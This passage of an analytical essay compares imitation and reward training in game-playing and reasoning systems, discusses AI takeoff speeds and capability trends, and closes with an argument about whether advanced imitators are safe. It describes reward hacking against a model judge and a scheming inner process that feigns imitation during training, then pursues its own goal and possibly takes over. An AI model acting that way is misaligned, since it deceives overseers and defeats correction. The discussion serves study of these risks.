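| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
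| Squared error in forecasting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

(The text of the paper credits the human-trained network with better forecasts of the winner, but the measured errors show the reverse.)

When both players used search, the one trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3% of professional moves. So the network that predicted people better played worse. This can happen because cross-entropy rewards typical moves rather than good ones. But the human games came from amateurs, and a network trained on professional games might have played better.

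After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Much of that margin came from its improved network. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same games, two changes each added about 600 rating points.

AlphaGo Master better shows the effect of human data. It used the same network design, search and reward training as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and also received hand-written features of the position. In January 2017, it won all 60 of its online games against the world's strongest professionals, so imitating people first did not limit it to their level once reward training followed. A larger AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, but the hand-written features might account for some of the difference.

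After reward training, AlphaGo Zero still depended on search for much of its strength. The larger version had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 without search, when it always played its network's most probable move. The lower rating was slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which did use search.

The program also rediscovered many standard corner sequences from human play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Yet it was late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early. The new variations could not have come from a vote among existing players, so they are much stronger evidence of discovery than anything in the ChessFormer experiments. AlphaZero, the program in Byrnes's thought experiment, later applied the same kind of self-play to chess and shogi. Such results make it easy to see why Silver later joined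 Sutton in arguing that human data limits a system.

### StarCraft II, where reward needed human games

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, estimates that the program AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. A game takes thousands of actions, so a player may not find out for several minutes whether an early decision was good.

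AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 winning games at ratings above 6,200. The resulting agents, one for each of the game's three races, had an average rating of 3,699, which was above 84% of ranked players but only about 200 points above the weakest players they had learned from.

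The agents then trained on reward for 44 days in a league where they played one another and their own earlier versions. Some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players and on average about 2,350 points higher than the imitation-only agents. By the game's rating formula, the imitation-only agents would win fewer than one game in 10,000 against opponents rated that much higher.

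Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, so the improvement did not come from inhuman speed. The improvement also did not clearly make AlphaStar better than the best players it had copied, because only one of the three final agents had a rating above 6,200, the minimum for the games used in the second stage of imitation.

In Go, reward worked well without human data. A smaller StarCraft experiment, with one map and one race, gave a very different result:

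| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reward without human data | 149 |
| Imitation without reward | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies also guiding the agent | 1,540 |

Reward alone produced a player worse than the game's easiest built-in opponent, which has a rating of 418 on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0. Adding reward after imitation helped only slightly until the researchers also used human games to keep the agent's play close to that of people.

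Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops. If it builds aircraft without knowing how to use them, it will lose more often, and reward training will make it less likely to build them again. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to find a precise sequence of thousands of actions by chance. The agent can instead learn such a strategy from human games, and reward training can then improve it.

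AlphaGo Zero needed this help less. It could use the exact rules of Go to try out continuations, and even when its network was poor, this search found somewhat better moves for the network to learn from. AlphaStar didn't search ahead, so it had to find good strategies by playing them.

### Rewarding correct answers

Language models start reward training much more like AlphaStar, which had already learned to imitate human players, than like AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. A model with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or program, so there would be almost nothing to reward. Developers therefore apply reward to models that have already learned to predict text.

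Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, tested how far reward can take such a model without worked demonstrations. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model pretrained by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program checked whether each final result was correct and in the right format. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned.

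The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Then $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

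On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, reward training raised the model's accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers still helped after this training, raising accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores after training are far above the average for human competitors, but that average is much lower than the best competitor's score.

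The model's answers also grew longer during training, reaching hundreds or thousands of tokens. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and an intermediate version suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Nobody had trained it on examples chosen to teach this behavior, but its pretraining text presumably included some, since people do write such things.

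Guo and colleagues left out human demonstrations because they suspected these would limit the model. They write that a model trained to replicate human thinking is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and can't explore better ways of reasoning that people don't use. This is the argument that an imitator can't do better than the people it imitates, applied to the steps of an answer rather than to the final answer.

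Their later model, DeepSeek-R1, offers a partial test. To make the reasoning easier to read, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. They then alternated between reward training and further fine-tuning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese National High School Olympiad 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reward only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
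| After the human-like examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After reward for reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| After fine-tuning on selected answers and other text | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Final R1, after more reward training | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

The model trained on human-like examples was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, and even the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Olympiad. That fits the idea that human ways of reasoning can hinder a model. But Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the small number of examples, and the final R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of human demonstrators, because reasoning in a human-like style is not the same as reasoning written by people.

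The same table also has evidence that imitation is powerful. Copying a few thousand examples of long reasoning raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that reward alone achieved. A model probably can't learn that much mathematics from a few thousand examples, so much of the ability must already have been there. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. They think unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation.

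Answers are hard to check reliably outside mathematics, programming and similar subjects. To score a piece of writing, developers may have to use another model as the judge, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. So the gain from 15.6% to 77.9% is a poor guide to how much reward would add in subjects without automatic checks.

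### New ability or better reliability

If a pretrained model already has the potential to solve hard problems, reward may only make it solve them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. (The lead author is not the Yue of the video game study in the previous section.)

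Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that a test has two problems. The pretrained model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. The scores would be:

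| Attempts per problem | Pretrained model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The reward-trained model does far better with one attempt at each problem, but the pretrained model solves more problems when both get enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared several open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained versions were ahead on the first attempt, in one case by nearly 30%. But the pretrained or instruction-tuned models they started from overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

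A model with hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that models found hardest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. The reward-trained model had also solved 25, with at least one valid solution for 23. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

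The pretrained models also gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the reward-trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning.

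If they are right, pretraining accounts for more of what reasoning models can do. A model that had mainly learned to predict text could already solve difficult competition problems, but too rarely for a single attempt to show it. This supports the earlier argument that a predictor's ordinary output can understate its ability.

This conclusion has limits, though. Yue and colleagues point out that, with enough attempts, any model that gives every token some probability will write every possible solution. A Go program that plays at random could in principle play every move of AlphaGo Zero's best game, but that wouldn't make it as good as AlphaGo Zero. The result is interesting only because many solutions appeared within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number.

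Greater reliability can also turn into new ability on long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If reward training raised its accuracy to 99% per step, it would succeed about 13% of the time. By the pass@k standard, with any realistic number of attempts, the first model can't do the task and the second can. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that a model answers in one go, and they suggest longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to get more from reward.

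*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title, that reward training can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's. A curriculum usually presents easier problems before harder ones, and DeepSeek's training method, in which the model answers each problem 16 times, shows why the order could matter. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one, so the model almost never learns from that problem. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 56%. Yue and colleagues' results may therefore reflect which problems developers chose, and in what order, more than the limits of reward training.

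### Aiming above the demonstrator

Reward training needs a score, but for many human activities nobody has defined one. Some methods are therefore designed to infer people's goals from demonstrations, then search for better ways to achieve them.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2019 method by Brown and colleagues that needs demonstrations ranked from worse to better. A system can use the ranking to learn a reward function that scores better demonstrations higher, and reinforcement learning can then look for behaviour that scores higher than any of them. For example, suppose a person drives three laps of a track at average speeds of 60, 70 and 80 kilometres an hour, and an observer ranks the faster laps higher. An imitator that copied a lap at random would average 70. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking and would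 lead the system to try 90.

But the ranking doesn't show whether this is safe. The same reward would favour 150 kilometres an hour, and we can't learn from the laps at what speed the car leaves the track. Extrapolation works only if whatever made one demonstration better than another keeps improving behaviour beyond the best of them. Besides the demonstrations, the system needs the ranking and somewhere to practise.

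*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, by Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, avoids ranking by having the designer list quantities to minimize, such as the time a movement takes and how jerky it is. A system counts as superhuman if it scores lower than every demonstration on every quantity. Its weighted total is then also lower, whatever the weights, as long as none is negative, so nobody needs to decide how much time matters compared with smoothness.

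This standard is demanding because if one person's movement is very fast but jerky and another's is very smooth but slow, there may be no movement that is both faster than the first and smoother than the second. Ziebart and colleagues note that as demonstrations accumulate, fewer solutions count as superhuman, and there can be none left. They therefore also measure the percentage of demonstrations that a system beats on every cost. For instance, a system that beats 14 out of 20 people on both time and smoothness is 70% superhuman.

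Their method minimises subdominance, which measures how far the system falls short of beating the demonstrations by a chosen margin. In a task where people moved a cursor to a target, an older method designed to infer people's goals was very sensitive to a few unusual demonstrations, while the new one was less so. But the guarantee covers only the costs the designer lists. If the designer forgets to include passing over a "delete" button, a system could be superhuman by this definition and still move the cursor across that button, which no careful person would do.

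*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* uses an actual reward, but its demonstrations only need to show how the situation changed, not what the demonstrator did. The system tries actions itself to learn which changes they produce, then uses this to infer the missing actions. It also compares its own results with the quality of the demonstrator's guidance, learning more from the demonstrator where the guidance looks useful and relying on its own experience elsewhere.

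The system scored up to 130% higher than a deep Q-network that learned from reward without demonstrations. This comparison measures how much demonstrations help reward training, not by how much the system beat its demonstrator. A second version can learn from demonstrators who have different actions available, such as a person whose hand can move in ways a robot's can't. This version learned up to 64% faster than the methods the researchers compared it with.

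Each of these methods adds information that recordings of behaviour lack, such as a ranking, a list of costs or a reward, so none of them refutes Proposition 1, which concerns a system that knows only what people did. They do suggest that a small amount of information about quality may improve a system a lot. This information can also be easier to provide than a better demonstration, since ranking a hundred laps takes much less skill than driving one faster than anybody has.

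### Why the credit is hard to divide

Imitation and reward training each make the other more effective, so the contribution attributed to reward depends on which is counted first. Subtracting a system's score before reward training from its score afterwards therefore doesn't isolate what reward contributed. In the StarCraft experiment, if imitation comes first, it accounts for 936 points and reward, with continued help from human games, for another 604. If reward comes first, it accounts for only 149 points, and adding human data accounts for the other 1,391. Both calculations are valid and total 1,540 points, but reward's contribution is about a quarter as large in the second.

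In the R1-Zero experiment, training with reward raised the pretrained model's AIME score by 62 percentage points, to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. Without pretraining, reward would almost certainly have added nothing, because a model that writes random tokens never earns a reward for a correct answer.

The amounts of human and machine-made data also don't show how much reward adds to imitation. AlphaProof, the mathematics program that Silver and Sutton cite, generated about a thousand proofs for each human one it started from, but it may have needed the human proofs to find its first ones. AlphaGo Master, by contrast, started from human games, which AlphaGo Zero turned out not to need.

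The effects of imitation and reward are even harder to separate in later models. DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reward training, and in the second round of fine-tuning it imitated answers selected from the output of a model that had already learned from reward. Queen, the chess-playing language model, similarly learned by imitating the results of search. Recent pretraining text probably also includes much writing by reward-trained models, so even a model trained only to predict text may have benefited indirectly from reward.

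AI systems have begun to produce new mathematics. A new theorem would show that a system had gone beyond what people had written down, but not which stage of training made that possible. To find out, researchers would have to give the pretrained model the same problem, the same tools and as many attempts as the finished system had. If the pretrained model found a proof in a few hundred attempts, prediction would deserve most of the credit. If it failed after millions, the case for crediting reward would be much stronger, though the finished system would still have started from what people wrote.

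## What this implies for gradual progress near human level

If imitation can bring a system to roughly human level but going further requires another method, AI progress might change speed around that level. People would have much less time to adapt if systems went from mediocre to superhuman in a few weeks rather than ten years.

### What counts as gradual

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that change will be gradual because before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he makes the testable prediction that the economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even his "slow takeoff" would be far faster than the world economy grows now. Other writers use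 the terms differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

Steady technical progress can also look sudden when measured by economic output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI progress may hardly show up in total output until AI is close to superintelligent. A reader who disputed the essay's curve proposed a different case, in which AI can do anything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If AI starts at about 1% of human output, the total grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% a year. Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before the one-year doubling, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires, even though AI output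 grew at the same rate throughout.

For the question of imitation, it is better to look at ability directly. Progress on a task is gradual if systems take years to go from clearly worse than skilled people to clearly better than the best of them, and no single new version accounts for most of the improvement.

### Three possible shapes

Progress could be fast up to the human range and slower beyond it, but only if most of a system's ability comes from human data, that data stops improving the system at about the same level on most tasks, and whatever replaces the data improves the system more slowly.

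Progress could instead continue at much the same pace if text prediction has no ceiling near human level, as Yudkowsky's examples suggest, or if other methods take over early enough and work about as fast. Gradual progress could still be quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

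Ability could also level off for years and then jump. That requires imitation to have a ceiling, and a better method to take a long time to find but improve quickly once found. Byrnes expects something like this in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks current AI is nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects someone to discover a simpler and far more powerful method, which will then need very little further research to surpass people. The result would be an extremely sharp takeoff, even if the AI never improved its own design. He guesses this might happen in 5 to 25 years.

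In single games, AI systems have already jumped in ability when reward training followed imitation, as AlphaStar did. AlphaStar did not plateau for years between the two stages because the researchers already had the next method ready.

### How an average can hide ceilings

Suppose a test has four tasks, and the best human scores 100 on each. On each task, an AI system gains 20 points a year until it reaches the limit of what imitation can teach, which is 40 points on task A, 60 on B, 80 on C and 100 on D. Its score on that task then stays the same for a year. The following year, developers apply another method that adds 40 points, and after that the score rises by 20 points a year again.

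| Year | A | B | C | D | Average | Average if every ceiling were 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 115 | 120 |
| 7 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

Progress on every task stops and then jumps, yet the average gains between 15 and 25 points each year. If every task had a ceiling of 60, the average would not change in the fourth year and would gain 40 points in the fifth.

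Real ceilings probably do differ. The ChessFormer that copied the weakest players became much better than them, while models that imitated strong players mostly remained weaker than those players. The example also assumes that the new method reaches each task in a different year. If a method reached many tasks at once, as reward training has to some extent, the average would be less smooth.

### The case for a slowdown

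In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) expects models that have only learned to predict text to improve more slowly once their output is about as good as the best human work, because they get their abilities by emulating what people write. He therefore thinks a common argument fails for these models. The argument is that nothing is special about human level, so an AI that improves rapidly up to that level will probably keep improving rapidly past it.

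He makes exceptions for skills that belong to the training process itself, such as learning languages or generalising from patterns. These don't come from copying people, so the old argument still applies to them. He also thinks the best predictor anyone could train on all existing text would contain a lot of implicit knowledge about the world, perhaps including some that people couldn't extract just by asking it for more text. He compares actual models to drunk versions of this ideal predictor, and says larger models are less drunk.

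Cotton-Barratt expects developers to get models well beyond human level by training them on measured success or by letting them reflect for longer. Developers could then train the next model on the products of that reflection, and repeat the process. He guessed in 2023 that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and bring the equivalent of years or decades of human progress. He calls this the "slow, boring" path to superintelligence, but thinks that once it worked well, it might yield in a year centuries' worth of progress in how to think.

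So Cotton-Barratt predicts that progress will slow near human level, but not stop there. A commenter objected that a model that kept getting better at predicting human text would eventually become superintelligent, and that the training data also include the output of computer programs. Cotton-Barratt replied that he did not deny that larger models would do some superhuman things. He meant that the main source of their improvement would stop working near human level, and that the other sources would probably be a bit slower. His prediction depends heavily on the other sources being slower, and the essay offers little evidence for that.

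Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar case in a talk in February 2024. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo quickly passed human level, but language models train on text written at human level, so their abilities rise quickly towards it and may then plateau. They could still know more subjects than any person and write faster, but without a new approach they might not exceed the best humans in each area. Ord thought that even with a new approach, progress might return to its earlier, slower pace, putting "a kink in the learning curves".

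A reader commenting on *The Precipice Revisited*, the published version of the talk, replied that this hypothesis could be checked and that the evidence they knew of did not strongly support a plateau. The level of human text is also unclear, because specialists write most of the text on some subjects but not on others. An imitator might therefore reach specialist level on one subject long before it gives better than ordinary advice on another.

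### Ord's later view

By 2025, Ord thought the kink had appeared. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited reports that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much computation as GPT-4. He also noted that OpenAI launched the model quietly and soon announced plans to withdraw it. He accepted that performance is hard to measure and that not everyone agreed with him.

Such a disappointment can happen even when a model still has more to learn from people. In the same interview, Ord says that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. That corresponds to a power law with an exponent of −0.05, since $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million. Under this law, ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of the error. GPT-4.5 could have followed the law exactly and still have seemed hardly better than GPT-4.

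Developers then began letting models do more computation for each answer. Ord compares pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and this newer approach to giving the employee more time to write each report. But the developer pays for the extra time whenever somebody uses the model. He estimates that using this approach in place of a hundredfold increase in pretraining makes each use about a hundred times as expensive. Two such steps would turn a system that costs $1 an hour to run into one that costs $10,000 an hour.

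Ord concludes that AI with human-level ability could affect the world gradually, because at first it might cost much more than hiring a person. Its spread would then depend on how quickly the price fell. This reason for gradual change is separate from any limit on what imitation can achieve, and it would hold even if AI ability rose suddenly.

Ord hasn't become confident that progress will be slow. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

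### Why a smooth loss doesn't guarantee smooth ability

Training loss falls quite predictably as developers add computation and data. Bowman (2023), in *A few technical points to keep in mind*, says that such trends track commercial value closely enough to drive investment, but that no one can use them to predict what the systems will be able to do.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and a model has the same loss, $\ell$ nats, on each digit. Its chance of getting any one digit right, given the correct digits before it, is $e^{-\ell}$, and its chance of getting the whole answer right is $e^{-10\ell}$:

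| Loss per digit | One digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.25% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The loss falls in equal steps, but most of the improvement in fully correct answers comes in the last step. A tester who scored each digit would see steady progress, while one who counted only fully correct answers would see almost none for a long time and then a sudden jump.

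Loss can also fall smoothly while performance plateaus. The Atari imitators' loss followed a smooth power law, but their scores levelled off at the demonstrator's average. The loss curve doesn't show where human level is either, since even very small models predict text better than people do.

### What the measured trends show

Measures of ability give more direct evidence, and two of the best known have risen faster since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts results from many tests on one scale. It estimates the ability $C_m$ of each model $m$ and the difficulty $D_b$ of each test $b$ together, so that the model's score on the test is approximately

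$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $\alpha_b$ measures how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. This lets us compare an old model with a new one even if they were scored on mostly different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests.

The index shows no slowdown so far. Its best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's latest flagship model at 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

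METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds out how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is about 3.6-fold growth a year, and every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold.

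These figures are less certain than they look. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. METR's horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours", but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its data therefore can't show whether the fast growth has continued since.

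Neither measure is designed to detect a ceiling at human quality. The index has no point that marks human level, and it averages tests on which imitation may have quite different ceilings. METR uses tasks that people can do, so a longer horizon means that a model can match a person's work on longer tasks, not that its work is better. A system could have a horizon of several weeks even if each step was only as good as a skilled person's, as long as it rarely made a mistake it couldn't fix.

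### The confound

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, in 2024, and other developers soon followed. So reward training became much more important in the same period in which both trends steepened. Developers also had models think longer about each answer and spent far more on computation. (Epoch AI's change of pace, in April 2024, came a few months before o1, but it is hard to date such a change exactly from noisy scores.)

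The lack of a visible plateau therefore doesn't show that imitation alone would have avoided one. Gains from pretraining may have become much smaller around the time of GPT-4.5, as Ord believes, while reward training more than made up for the loss, which would have kept both measures rising. Or pretraining may never have come close to a ceiling, and reward training added to its gains.

The trends fit less well with the slowdown that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected after a change of method, because progress has so far been faster since the change. But METR's tasks, and many of those behind Epoch AI's index, have answers that a program can check, and reward training works best on such tasks. If imitation does have a ceiling near human level, the slowdown should appear first in work that is hard to score, such as business strategy or writing history, and neither trend provides much evidence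 about such work.

A better test would follow a series of increasingly large models trained only on human text, ideally written before text from reward-trained models became common on the web. Researchers would need to give each model many attempts per problem to avoid underrating it. If scores still levelled off near those of the people who wrote about each subject, that would be good evidence for a ceiling. If they kept rising past the best people's scores, imitation alone could account for smooth progress.

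### Whether advanced imitators would be dangerous

The way a system gets its abilities may also affect how dangerous it is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept everyone's death if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and its training would have pushed it away from such behaviour.

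They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents without imposing the same burden on imitators.

Cohen and Hutter allow that an imitator may understand more than people do, since it might need superhuman ability to predict them well. They assume only that an advanced imitator acts so much like a person that nobody could easily tell the difference. For example, if someone asks it to continue a story about an AI that takes over the world, it will write what a human author would. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the story would not contain a plan that works.

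Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter consider are about what might happen inside the imitator. To predict people well, it may need an internal process that plans, and that process could have its own goal. In one version, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the process deliberately imitates people during training so that training won't change it. Once people start to rely on the system, the process pursues its own goal instead. If this is possible, an excellent record of imitation is not evidence that the system will keep behaving like a person.

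Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would have little reason to think about the world after training. Training keeps the process only if it improves predictions, which requires it to understand its effects within one short computation, not its possible effects on the rest of the world. They also argue that training would tend to gradually remove it. Some other part of the network must already work out what a person would do, so the scheming process only has to approve the result. A part that always approved would do this equally well, so training could put the process's weights to better use.

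They admit that this second reply is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built, since the network might use the same weights for both imitation and scheming. They also note that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation.

Another objection is that an imitator may learn to pursue goals optimally, because "achieve this goal" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human plans from optimal ones. The chess and Atari results somewhat support this, since the imitators did not start to play perfectly just because their demonstrators were trying to win.

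The argument is fairly convincing for one faithful imitator in familiar situations. It is weaker for a million copies that work together day and night, because no human has been in that position, so the data don't show what a person would do there. An imitator's errors could also compound until it reaches situations where it no longer acts like a person.

This argument applies even less well to today's leading AI systems, because their developers also train them by reward. If reward takes systems beyond human level, the argument stops being a reason for reassurance at about the point where they become more capable than we are.
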